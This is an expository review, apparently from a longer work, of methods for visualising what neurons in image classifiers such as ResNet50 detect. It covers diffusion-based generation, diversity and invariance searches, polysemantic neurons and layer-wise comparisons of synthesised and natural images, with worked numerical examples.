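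The pictures of water are more relevant here, because Augustin and colleagues mention no adversarial training for SE-ResNet-D 152. These pictures are some evidence that DiG-IN can produce clean images for the neurons of an ordinary network. But their activations also exceed those of real photographs by the widest margin, and Augustin and colleagues did not check them against photographs of each kind of water.

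## Other ways of using diffusion models: prompts, guided sampling and inversion

DiG-IN adjusts both the starting noise and the text vectors, while DiffExplainer and DEXTER adjust only the prompt. EnergyDPS uses no prompt and changes the picture itself to raise the activation while the diffusion model is removing noise. FeatInv trains a diffusion model to turn ResNet50's final feature maps back into pictures, rather than raising an activation. Restricting what a search can change makes adversarial artifacts harder to produce, but also makes it easier to miss what activates the neuron most.

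### Searching for a prompt

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, replace some words of the prompt with adjustable vectors, known as a soft prompt. To visualise neuron j, they

maximise E_z[ a_j( G(z, t) ) ] over t

where t is the soft prompt, z the starting noise and G the whole generator. The program draws new noise at every step, so a prompt succeeds only if it raises the activation in many different pictures. DiG-IN, by contrast, optimises a single picture. Averaging over the noise makes artifacts that work in only one picture unlikely, but it doesn't exclude artifacts altogether. The soft prompt need not match any real word, so it can move every picture towards an odd texture that happens to excite the neuron.

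For neurons in the final feature layer of a robust ResNet50, Pennisi and colleagues also include a class c for which the neuron matters:

minimise E_z[ −log P(c | G(z, t)) − a_j( G(z, t) ) ] over t

They use the pictures to decide whether a neuron is core or spurious for that class. Since a neuron usually contributes to several classes, a picture that only excites the neuron might show an object from another class. They generate ten pictures from the finished prompt and use a segmentation program to search for the object that the class name describes. If the object fills too little of the picture on average, they call the neuron spurious. Their test set has 90 classes from *Salient ImageNet*, 15 for each possible number of spurious neurons among the top five.

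The class term makes the pictures harder to interpret. Suppose the neuron responds to sand and the class is "fiddler crab". Drawing a crab is an easy way to raise the crab probability, so a crab may well appear even though the neuron doesn't respond to it. Pennisi and colleagues expect the object to be missing in such cases, because they think a spurious feature alone is enough for the classifier to predict the class. DiG-IN's bee edits suggest that it isn't always enough, since raising the spurious neuron's activation mostly lowered the confidence in "bee".

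### Restricting the search to real words

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the prompt to real vocabulary. Their method repeats six steps:

1. Take a sentence with a blank, such as "a picture of a …", and put one adjustable vector of 768 numbers in front of it.
2. Let BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, score each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary for the blank.
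3. Choose one entry with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and takes the highest, but lets a gradient pass back as if the choice were smooth.
4. Look up the same word in the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder.
5. Draw a picture with Stable Diffusion and measure the activation of the chosen neuron.
6. Pass the gradient back through all of this and update the vector. BERT, Stable Diffusion and the classifier stay fixed.

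The loss depends on what the program visualises. For a hidden-layer neuron with activation n, the loss is −n, so each extra unit of activation lowers it by the same amount. For a class, n is the probability after the softmax and the loss is −log n. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.69, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.12.

The gradient is too weak to guide the search well by the time it reaches the adjustable vector. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore track each word's average performance and add a second loss that makes BERT more likely to choose the best word so far. Using the average prevents a single lucky picture from determining which word counts as best.

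For class outputs, DEXTER counted how many of 100 pictures per class the classifier assigned to the intended class. Adding the second loss raised the average from 11.8 to 75.4 with six blanks, and from 23.7 to 43.9 with one. Using just the class name as the prompt scored 64.7. Almost all of DEXTER's advantage over the class name came from classes with spurious features, where it scored 63.0 against 43.1. For classes with core features, the scores were 87.9 and 86.4. The difference makes sense if the classifier relies on the surroundings, since the class name mainly specifies the object.

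DEXTER's neuron experiments used the final feature layer of a robust ResNet50. They covered the top five neurons for each of 30 classes. In 15 of these classes all five neurons were spurious, and in the other 15 all five were core. The experiments used a single blank, which had done much worse than six blanks on classes, though one word may be enough for a neuron that detects one thing. None of the pictures for the five "dog sled" neurons showed a sled, which agrees with the workers, who had labelled all five as spurious. DEXTER also tested a standard ResNet50, AlexNet and a vision transformer, but only on class outputs.

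Carnemolla and colleagues showed 100 participants pictures from DEXTER and DiffExplainer next to heatmaps from *Salient ImageNet*. Participants more often chose DEXTER's pictures as similar in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's as similar in shape, texture or colour. They also chose "no similarity" less often for DEXTER. Carnemolla and colleagues describe DiffExplainer's pictures as often abstract, and credit DEXTER's words with keeping its pictures coherent. But if a neuron responds to a texture, an abstract picture of that texture may be the more accurate one. The heatmaps can't be used to check this, because they show only where a neuron responds.

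DEXTER is well protected against adversarial artifacts because it chooses one of 30,522 words, which takes less than 15 bits of information, and Stable Diffusion generates the picture from that word. However, even the best word may match a neuron poorly, as "water" did for two of the neurons that DiG-IN visualised.

### The closest distribution with a high activation

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that prompts lose information about a network's internal units, many of which respond to things that are hard to put into words. They start by asking how a set of pictures should differ from ordinary photographs to show what a unit detects.

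Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and q(x) the distribution of the pictures we show to someone. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved from p:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log( q(x) / p(x) ) ]

It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Of all the distributions whose mean activation is at least m, Zhou and colleagues look for the one with the smallest divergence from p. If natural images already have a mean activation of m, the answer is p itself. Otherwise it has the form

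q_β(x) = p(x) · e^(β·a(x)) / Z(β), with Z(β) = E_p[ e^(β·a(x)) ]

where a(x) is the activation and β is a positive number that makes the mean activation equal to m. To see why, take any other distribution q and write out its divergence from q_β:

KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β·E_q[a(x)] + log Z(β)

The left side can't be negative. If q has a mean activation of at least m, it follows that

KL(q‖p) ≥ β·m − log Z(β)

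For q_β, the left side is zero and the mean is exactly m, so q_β reaches this bound. Any other distribution lies above it.

This reweights natural images by their activation. If one image's activation is one unit higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e^β. As β grows without limit, only the images with the highest activation remain, which is what activation maximisation aims for. A small β keeps the images natural but barely favours those that activate the neuron.

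Zhou and colleagues compare this with a sharp cutoff, which keeps only the images above a threshold, much as we do when we look at a neuron's top photographs. For the same mean activation, the cutoff's divergence is always at least as large. The images it keeps also tend to be just above the threshold, so moving the threshold slightly can replace many of them.

They also prove that prompts can't do better than q_β. If q is any distribution that a prompt can produce with a mean activation of at least m, then

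KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)

The last term is the penalty for using a prompt. But the same inequality holds for any restricted set of distributions, and it doesn't give the size of the penalty. If some prompt produces q_β, the penalty is zero. We would need experiments to find out whether it is large in practice.

### A texture the generator rarely draws

The principle also depends on having the right p. A diffusion model only approximates the distribution of natural images, and it may almost never generate some things that occur in photographs.

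Suppose a neuron responds to woven texture. Close-ups of bare weave give it an activation of 8, and baskets, which show less weave, give it 4. Close-ups make up 1% of photographs, but the generator almost always produces whole objects, and only one in 100,000 of its pictures is a close-up. One in a trillion has an adversarial artifact that raises the activation to 20. The last three columns of the table show what q_β would contain with this generator.

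| Picture | Activation | Share of generator's pictures | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything else | 0 | 95% | 26% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Basket | 4 | 5% | 74% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| Close-up of weave | 8 | 0.001% | 0.8% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Picture with an artifact | 20 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.01% | 32% | 99.9% |

For β = 1, the basket's weight is 0.05 × e⁴ = 2.73 and the close-up's is 0.00001 × e⁸ = 0.03. Everything else has a weight of 0.95, so baskets make up 2.73 / 3.71, or 74%, of the pictures. Someone looking at them would conclude that the neuron detects baskets. Raising β doesn't help, because artifacts dominate before close-ups become common, and the close-ups' share never gets much above 5%. If the calculation used the true share of close-ups in photographs, they would make up 89% of the pictures at β = 1.

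A tight prior blocks the artifact, but it may replace the neuron's odd preference with a familiar object that has something in common with it. Loosening the prior allows both the odd preference and the artifact, and we can't tell from the activation which one we are looking at.

The example also shows that the smallest divergence isn't always the most informative choice. At β = 1.5 the mean activation is about 9, higher than that of the weave, but it comes mostly from mixing baskets with artifacts. A sharp cutoff at 6 would select almost nothing but weave, since the generator draws ten million close-ups for every artifact, but we would need to generate about 100,000 pictures to find a single close-up. Looking at the photographs with the highest activations would be much easier. They would show weave and give us a range to check the generated pictures against, so that an activation of 4 would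 look too low and one of 20 suspiciously high.

### Guiding the picture while it forms

Zhou and colleagues' sampler, EnergyDPS, draws approximately from q_β with a diffusion model that works on pixels and takes no text. At each denoising step i, the program uses the noisy picture x_i to estimate the finished picture x̂_0, measures the activation on that estimate and adds the gradient to the ordinary denoising step:

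x_(i−1) = (ordinary denoising step from x_i) + ζ_i · β · ∂a(x̂_0)/∂x_i

Here ζ_i sets the step size. The guidance affects the whole generation process and doesn't require training a new model for each unit.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler that applied the exact correction at every noise level would draw from q_β. The exact correction depends on all the finished pictures that x_i could still become, weighted by how likely each one is. EnergyDPS replaces them with the single estimate x̂_0, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The last guidance step also comes after the last denoising step, so any faint adversarial pattern it adds stays in the picture.

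They tested the method on a convolutional network from DINOv3, a family of vision models trained without labels, rather than on ResNet50. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list, and mainly visualised those entries, called features, rather than neurons. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing even where individual neurons are polysemantic.

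For 100 features, they tuned each method to reach roughly the activation of the best photographs. They then scored the pictures with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two automatic measures of image quality:

| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 |
| EnergyDPS with a generator of faces | – | 0.48 | 6.74 |

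Four people and two AI models also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly the pictures for each feature shared a concept, without knowing which method had made them. All six gave EnergyDPS the highest average, although one person's average for it was only slightly above their average for MACO (2.90 against 2.77).

DiffExplainer's result fits poorly with the claim that prompts can't reach internal units. Its pictures activated the features almost as strongly as those from other methods, but they lacked clarity. DEXTER's result fits the claim better. Its best picture for one feature reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This is only one feature, but we would expect this result if no single word describes the feature.

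The last row of the table shows that the quality scores measure little about the feature itself. Zhou and colleagues replaced their generator with one trained only on faces, and interpret the lower scores as a sign that a narrow prior distorts the explanation. But the face generator still beat MACO on both measures. Evidently, a generator can score well by producing good-looking pictures, even when it was trained only on faces and the features have nothing to do with them.

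Further experiments changed the pictures while keeping the activation high. Zhou and colleagues added a second objective, which was to match a description of a great white shark. The match score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content of the pictures changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. When they replaced this second objective with closeness to a fixed reference image, the pictures came to resemble the reference and the activation stayed roughly constant.

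Zhou and colleagues take this as a warning against adding a class or a description to the objective, as DiffExplainer does for the final feature layer. It may also be a warning about the sampler. If the reference image barely activates the feature, a near copy with an activation of 16 could well contain an adversarial artifact, but it could also contain a small, visible piece of what the feature detects. Measuring the reference's activation and inspecting how the two images differ would help to tell which.

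The choice of β also affects interpretation. For one feature, pictures with moderate activations showed green surfaces with white lines, like a tennis court, while those with the strongest activations reliably showed a tennis ball. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would miss the court-like surfaces.

Results for single neurons were much worse. In GPT-5.4's ratings of EnergyDPS pictures for 100 random neurons and 100 random features, the pictures had a reasonably clear shared concept for 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many neurons mix several concepts. We can't assume the 28% holds for ResNet50, because its final neurons feed class scores directly. But the result suggests that a better generator won't make every neuron easy to interpret.

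Gradient ascent can also visualise features inside the diffusion model itself. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does this by optimising a latent, starting from a picture made with the feature already amplified. The results concern what the generator has learned, not what a classifier's neurons detect.

### Reconstructing a picture from the whole map

Choosing a picture to excite one neuron puts no constraint on the other 2,047. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) instead looks for a picture that would produce all 2,048 of ResNet50's final feature maps at once, matching the values at each of the 49 positions. It uses a standard ResNet50, not a robust one.

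The method builds on a ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of a diffusion model that adds its outputs to those of the frozen original. The program runs a photograph through ResNet50, enlarges the 7 by 7 feature maps to 32 by 32 and feeds them to the ControlNet through a small convolutional network. The ControlNet learns to help remove noise from that photograph. After three passes through ImageNet's training images, it can generate pictures that match a new photograph's maps, with a different picture for each random start.

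Unlike the other methods, FeatInv never follows a gradient that raises one of ResNet50's activations, so nothing pushes it to add adversarial patterns. Results from other networks give some support for this. ResNet50 gave 63% of the reconstructions the same top class as the original photograph, and two newer networks, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, did so for 60% and 65%. If the reconstructions kept their class only because of quirks in ResNet50, the newer networks should have matched the original class much less often.

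To see how much the positions matter, Neukirch and colleagues trained another version on the averages of the maps, which are the 2,048 activations of the final feature layer. They reconstructed 10,000 photographs with each version. They also generated pictures from the class name alone, and the table gives the share of these pictures that ResNet50 assigned to that class. The cosine similarity compares the maps of the photograph and the reconstruction position by position, and is 1 if they point in the same direction.

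| What the generator received | Same top class | Class in top five | Cosine similarity | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maps | 63% | 87% | 0.40 | 12.32 |
| Their averages | 22% | 47% | 0.09 | 26.37 |
| The class name | 68% | 89% | – | about 29 |

Neukirch and colleagues conclude that the averages are too coarse for this purpose. This is a fair explanation for the cosine similarity, because the averages contain no information about position. It can't explain the class result, because ResNet50 computes its class scores from the averages alone. A picture that reproduced them exactly would get the same class every time, so the 22% must be due to the generator not reproducing them.

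A generator given only the class name also scores about 63% (last row), so agreement on the class is weak evidence that a reconstruction reflects the details of the maps. The pictures are better evidence, because objects in the ResNet50 examples mostly appear in the right places, which a generator couldn't achieve from the class name alone. Their colours and textures often differ from the photograph, though. ConvNeXt's reconstructions kept more of the colours and textures, with a cosine similarity of 0.61.

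This suggests that ResNet50's last maps record what is in an image and where more reliably than how it looks, which we could not learn from a picture of a single neuron. But the result may partly reflect the generator. The cosine similarity is 0.40, so much of what the maps contain is missing from the pictures, and the diffusion model has filled the gaps with likely content. FeatInv has a tight prior in this sense, so if a map records an unusual texture that the generator seldom draws, the reconstruction may show a more ordinary one.

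Inversion can also show what a single component of the maps corresponds to. Neukirch and colleagues reduced one component of ConvNeXt's maps to a quarter of its strength, generated pictures from the original and altered maps with the same random starts, and looked at where the pictures differed. For photographs of indigo buntings, three components corresponded to the sky and background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves. Increasing a component worked less well, perhaps because it produced larger values than the generator had seen in training.

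They tried this with groups of directions, not single neurons, but the same procedure would work for one map of ResNet50. One could weaken the map of a neuron that seems to detect sand and see whether the sand disappears from the reconstruction. One should then run the new picture through ResNet50 to check that the neuron's activation fell while most of the others stayed the same. Otherwise the missing sand might be due only to what the generator associates with the altered map.

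## Changing the image while the activation holds

Even if activation maximisation found the image that excites a neuron most, it could miss many other images that look quite different but excite the neuron almost as strongly.

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two kinds of cell in the brain's visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and angle at one exact position. A complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever they fall. In the paper's model of a complex cell, every position gives more than 80% of the maximum activation, but one gives slightly more than the rest. Four of six searches from different random starts ended at that position. The resulting picture is the same as for a simple cell, so it doesn't show that the complex cell responds to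 the stripes at other positions too.

### Several images at once

To show a neuron's range, Cadena and colleagues optimise a batch of images together, starting from noise. They maximise

Σ a(x_i) + α · Σ log P(x_i) + λ · min over i ≠ j of d(x_i, x_j)

The first sum adds up the activations. The second is an image prior, where P is the probability that a separate model of natural images assigns to each image. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured in the activations of the layer just below the neuron. A larger λ makes the images more different but lowers their activations. Cadena and colleagues try values from 0.02 to 20.48 and keep the largest one at which the average activation stays above 90% of the maximum.

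It matters that they use the smallest distance and not the average. Suppose six images show the same stripes at different positions, measured in degrees of one full cycle. If three are at 0° and three at 180°, the pairs differ by 108° on average. Six evenly spaced images also differ by 108° on average, although they show six positions instead of two. The smallest distance is 0° in the first case and 60° in the second, so it favours the more varied batch. (Cadena and colleagues claim that the average actually prefers the two groups. By this count it is a tie, but their choice is right either way.)

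In one layer of VGG-19, Cadena and colleagues' method made the images between two and 100 times as different, by this measure, while reducing activation by at most 10%. A network with random weights tolerated much less variation, so VGG-19 must have learned this tolerance in training. ResNet50's neurons tolerated less variation than VGG-19's, but the researchers tested only ResNet50's early layers.

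*Feature Visualization* uses a similar term that compares the textures of images. For each image, the program multiplies the maps of a layer in pairs and adds up the products over all positions:

G_kl = Σ over positions of map_k · map_l

It then penalises the cosine similarity between the tables G of different images. These tables record which patterns occur together but not where, so moving an object barely reduces the penalty.

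For one GoogLeNet neuron, a single optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron mostly responds to fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

A diversity term rewards every difference between images, even one that has nothing to do with the neuron. Suppose two images show wires and both excite a wire neuron. Drawing a cougar in one of them is an easy way to make them differ, and it doesn't lower the activation if the neuron doesn't respond to cougars. Someone who saw only that image might conclude that the neuron detects cougars. The unrelated eyes that Olah and colleagues warn about could appear in the same way. They also warn that the images may differ in unnatural ways. For a neuron that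 responds to balls, one might want separate pictures of soccer balls and tennis balls, but the term doesn't favour that difference over any other.

Measuring distance inside the network creates another problem, because two images can be far apart by this measure but look the same to us. In a standard network, a faint pattern can change a whole layer's activations as easily as one neuron's.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

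Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, compare each new picture with a reference image instead of with the rest of a batch. Write x* for the reference and s(x) for the activation of the chosen unit. Let f(x) be either the pixel values or the activations of an earlier layer. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS), has two settings:

- To hold the activation, make ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ as large as possible and |s(x) − s(x*)| as small as possible.
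- To silence the unit, make ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ as small as possible and |s(x) − s(x*)| as large as possible. (The reference already excites the unit strongly, so in practice the activation falls.)

SnS searches without computing gradients. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts 4,096 numbers, which a generator trained on natural images turns into a picture. In each of up to 500 rounds, the algorithm produces 50 pictures and uses the best 30% to guide the next round. Because the two goals conflict, one picture beats another outright only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. When the aim is to hold the activation, a picture with distance 200 and an activation loss of 1 beats one with distance 150 and a loss of 2. The first picture ties with one that has distance 250 and a loss of 3, but ranks higher because its loss is smaller.

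The main tests used 77 readout units, which are class scores, in a standard and a robust ResNet50. The references were images synthesised to excite each unit as much as possible. In the robust network, the pictures meant to hold the activation ended up at an average pixel distance of 271 from their references and lost 34% of the activation, so it held only loosely. Most of them still excited the unit as strongly as the top 0.1% of natural images. They were also farther from the references than rotated, shifted or rescaled copies were, and the most extreme of those copies lost much more activation.

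A distance of 271 is extreme, since two images with colour values from 0 to 1 can differ by at most 388, and no image is more than 194 away from uniform mid-grey. Reaching 271 requires making many dark areas bright and many bright areas dark. A large pixel distance may therefore have little to do with what the picture shows, and Tausani and colleagues found that these pictures differed from the references mainly in brightness and contrast.

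When SnS measured distance in a middle layer instead, texture and colour changed most. With a late layer, the viewpoint or the number of objects tended to change. A simple classifier could identify from the pixels which of the three distances SnS had used. It was almost perfect for the standard network and more than 80% accurate for the robust one, compared with 33% for guessing. The kind of variety SnS finds therefore depends heavily on how we measure the difference between images.

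Silencing a unit in the robust network took an average change of 72, which is 24 times the radius used in adversarial training. This lowered the activation by 111%, so the class score fell below zero. Tausani and colleagues call these images adversarial, but they describe the changes as meaningful and not noise-like, so most are probably not adversarial artifacts. A smaller change might also work, because the generator can't draw most faint pixel patterns and the search could have missed it.

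### What people recognised

Tausani and colleagues also tested whether people could still recognise the object when the class score held. They chose 12 classes, such as "cup" and "goldfish", and used ten photographs of each as references. For each photograph, they made six pictures, one for each of the three distances in each of the two networks. The test also included the photographs themselves and images that maximise the class scores. Each of the 25 participants saw 540 images, half of the full set. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a brief blank and then random noise, and the participant chose one of the 12 class names. Guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

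People recognised the robust network's pictures significantly more often than the standard network's. For the robust network, they did best when SnS measured distance in pixels, worse with the middle layer and worst with the late layer. For the standard network, they did best with the late layer, and there was no significant difference between pixels and the middle layer.

Tausani and colleagues plot the human accuracies without listing the values, but they list the accuracies of other trained networks on the same task. The table gives averages for six standard and six robust networks.

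| Distance measured in | Made for robust ResNet50: robust networks correct | Standard networks correct | Made for standard ResNet50: robust networks correct | Standard networks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 93.6% | 84.3% | 22.4% | 39.7% |
| Middle layer | 85.7% | 72.2% | 25.6% | 47.6% |
| Late layer | 88.8% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 77.9% |

The accuracies of all the robust networks, but only some of the standard ones, correlated strongly with people's. However, the robust networks did slightly better on the robust ResNet50's late-layer pictures than on its middle-layer ones, while people did worse.

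Testing only the images that maximise activation would have made the robust network look better than it is, because people recognised those images about as well as photographs. Recognition declined only when SnS moved away from a reference image, and it declined most for changes in the late layer.

The results for the standard network show that a clean-looking picture may not contain a recognisable object. The generator had learned from natural images, the search used no gradients, and the pictures lacked the fine noise typical of standard networks. Yet when SnS measured distance in pixels, robust networks identified only 22.4% of the pictures. The class scores were probably still high, because in similar runs from synthesised references, even the searches that used all 500 rounds averaged 77% of the highest score for any training photograph. Something other than a recognisable object must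 have kept the scores up.

However, these pictures are also far from any of the network's usual inputs. Their distance from their reference photographs was about 281, compared with 143 between two photographs of the same class. A high score on such a picture may reveal little about how the network responds to ordinary photographs.

### From class scores to neurons

All the pictures in the human experiment were made for class scores, not for neurons of the final feature layer. A class score is a weighted sum of those neurons' activations, so changing an image can alter the activations but leave the score the same. Suppose a neuron for handles and a neuron for rims each have a weight of 0.5 for "cup". If the first has an activation of 4 and the second 0, they add 2 points to the score, and they still add 2 points if the activations swap.

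A final-layer neuron's activation is an average over its feature map, so it doesn't depend on how the values are spread across the map. Only experiments can show what other changes the neuron tolerates.

The recognition test doesn't transfer directly either, because it needs a correct answer, such as "cup" for a picture made for the "cup" score, and a neuron has no official label. One could instead ask people which of two new photographs activates the neuron more. Silencing would also look different, since a final-layer neuron's activation can't fall below zero.

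Tausani and colleagues applied SnS to hidden units of both networks, 50 from a middle layer and 50 from a late one. Even the late units aren't final-layer neurons, because their layer lies inside a block of the last stage and each unit is a single position in a map. Tausani and colleagues report that the pictures varied widely except in the region the unit responded to, which made that region easier to identify. This would be useful for a final-layer neuron too, and SnS could be applied to one because it only needs to measure activations. But the volunteers did not judge any of the hidden-unit pictures.

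### Neurons that respond to several things

If a search turns one object into an unrelated one while a neuron's activation holds, an adversarial artifact is an obvious explanation, but the neuron may really respond to both objects, since some neurons are polysemantic.

Görgün and colleagues looked for such neurons in a standard ResNet50. For each neuron, they grouped 1,000 image patches with k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of clusters around their averages. They then used VITAL, their method of matching the features of reference images, to build a picture for each cluster from 50 patches. The pictures showed a burrito and a dog's body for neuron 485, a mattress and a race car for neuron 909, an abacus and a bell pepper for neuron 1431, and a submarine, lotion and a bulbul (a songbird) for neuron 1524. MACO's pictures for the same neurons mixed these things together.

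Separate pictures don't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because k-means returns however many clusters the user specifies. VITAL also produced varied pictures when Görgün and colleagues clustered the photographs within each of three classes. The patches are stronger evidence, because if real patches of burritos and of dogs both strongly excite neuron 485, it responds to both, regardless of the pictures VITAL produces. Görgün and colleagues show only four such neurons and don't report how common they are.

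Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, group photographs by how the network arrives at the activation. They take the 100 ImageNet test photographs that excite neuron k most and calculate how much each unit i in the layer below contributes:

R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i

Here A_i is the unit's activation, and the gradient gives its effect on the neuron. K-means then groups these lists of contributions into clusters. In the paper's terms, each cluster corresponds to a circuit, a part of the network that excites the neuron for one kind of image.

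Suppose the layer below has three units, which respond to letters, an orca's markings and water, and that their gradients are 0.5, 0.75 and 0. Water then has no effect on the neuron.

| Photograph | Activations (letters, markings, water) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Sign indoors | 6, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Sign by the sea | 6, 0, 8 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Orca | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 3, 0 |

The sign by the sea is closer to the orca (7.2) than to the other sign (8) when distance is measured by activations. When it is measured by contributions, the two signs are identical and the orca is 4.2 away. Contributions leave out anything in the photograph that doesn't affect the neuron. Such irrelevant content was also the problem that the cougar caused for diversity terms.

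Neuron 1381 in the final feature layer of Dreyer and colleagues' ResNet50 responds to both printed letters and orcas, and PURE separated the two. Görgün and colleagues took their ResNet50 from a different source, so neuron 1381 may not be the same neuron in both models. Across the layer, Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the relevant crops of the photographs were, and found that PURE's clusters were more distinct than clusters based on the final feature layer's activations.

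It is unclear how many neurons are polysemantic. When Dreyer and colleagues split each neuron's crops into two clusters using CLIP, the crops within a cluster were much more alike than the unsplit set for "a few hundred" of the 2,048 neurons. But when they picked five neurons at random and looked at their crops, they judged three to be polysemantic. Five neurons are too few for an estimate, and the two counts use different standards.

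CLIP can also separate images that excite a neuron through the same feature. Neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP put the dogs and the windmills in separate clusters. A search that turned a dog into a windmill could therefore look like a jump between unrelated things, even if the neuron was still responding to the same feature. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest using human judgements in future work.

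### What a steady activation proves

Suppose a search turns a picture of letters into a picture of an orca while the neuron's activation stays at 6. The simplest check is to show the network ordinary photographs of orcas. If they also excite the neuron, it probably does detect orcas. If they don't, something else in the picture is causing the activation, possibly an artifact. PURE can also assign the picture to the cluster of photographs with the most similar contributions, but this is weak evidence by itself because some cluster is always the nearest, even for an image of static.

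Smaller changes can mislead as well. If a red object turns blue and the activation stays at 6, colour may still matter to the neuron. Losing the red might have lowered the activation by 2, and the search might have made up the difference with a faint pattern elsewhere. The search favours this kind of compensation because it has to hold the activation. To test for colour without it, one could recolour the object in a photograph with image-editing software, an edit not chosen for its effect on the neuron, and measure the activation again. If it stays close to 6 in many photographs, colour probably doesn't matter much for that object.

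Changing the image while the activation holds would show which changes don't affect the neuron, but not what it detects. The neuron may detect something the varied pictures have in common, but that feature may come from the generator instead. If every picture has grass, perhaps the generator usually draws the object on grass. Removing the grass from photographs would test whether the neuron responds to it.

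A varied set of pictures can also be incomplete. The search can find only images the generator can produce, and clustering can fail to separate everything a neuron responds to. Dreyer and colleagues split neuron 141 into two groups, but the neuron seemed to respond to three different things, so one group was still a mixture.

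## Whether synthesised images are processed like natural ones

A synthesised image can produce the same activation in a neuron as a photograph through different intermediate computations, and activations in earlier layers may reveal the difference. When a network classifies a photograph of a cat, units that detect fur, ears and paws presumably respond before the cat score rises. If a synthesised image of a cat raises the score without activating those units, it doesn't show why photographs of cats score highly.

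Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a numerical check in *Don't trust your eyes*. They tried it on the class scores of InceptionV1 because we know what a "cat" score should respond to, whereas for a hidden neuron we are still trying to find that out.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

In each layer, the check compares a photograph's activations with those from another photograph of the same class, a photograph of a different class, and an image synthesised for the first photograph's class. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each activation by its rank within the layer and compares the ranks:

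ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a unit's ranks for the two images, and n is the number of units. The result is 1 if the ranks agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives an invented example with five units, in which every image is compared with the first photograph.

| Image | Activations | Ranks | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 9, 4, 7, 1, 2 | 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 | – | – |
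| Second cat photograph | 6, 3, 8, 0, 1 | 4, 3, 5, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 8, 1, 3, 5, 2 | 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 | 14 | 0.3 |
| Synthesised cat | 3, 6, 9, 1, 4 | 2, 4, 5, 1, 3 | 12 | 0.4 |

Geirhos and colleagues then rescale the correlation so that 1 stands for the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 for the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesised cat scores

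(0.4 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) ≈ 0.17

so in this layer it is only slightly more like a photograph of a cat than the aeroplane is.

Real layers are much larger. InceptionV1's largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each position in each map, and the check covers 138 layers and sub-layers. Geirhos and colleagues estimate that comparing all of ImageNet's validation photographs would take about 1,800 years, so they picked ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each class with the Fourier recipe and its random movements, and sampled from the possible pairs. They left out photographs that InceptionV1 misclassified.

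Over the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images were only about as similar to photographs of their own class as photographs of other classes were. Their similarity to their own class rose only in the last third. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same pattern.

We would expect the rise at the end, since the search pushed up the class score and the last layers feed directly into that score. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in a late layer can come from different activations in earlier layers. They accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but they expect it to match photographs in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images.

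### What a score of zero means

A score of 0 means that a synthesised cat is as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes are. This is still some similarity, because any two photographs have a good deal in common.

Suppose that in some layer, 40% of the variance in a photograph's activations follows a pattern that all photographs share. Another 10% follows a pattern specific to its class, and the remaining 50% is peculiar to that photograph. Two photographs of the same class then have a (Pearson) correlation of 0.5, and two from different classes 0.4. Now take a synthesised image with the same 10% for the class but none of the pattern that all photographs share. Its correlation with photographs of its class is 0.1, and its score is

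(0.1 − 0.4) / (0.5 − 0.4) = −3

The image scores far below an unrelated photograph, although it contains everything that sets the class apart.

So the scores near 0 on InceptionV1 have two possible explanations. The synthesised images may have what all photographs share but nothing of the class, or they may have some of the class pattern but less of what photographs share. Comparing synthesised cats with photographs of aeroplanes would help to tell which. If synthesised cats are closer to photographs of cats than to photographs of aeroplanes, the layer has responded to something about cats, even if the images are very unlike photographs.

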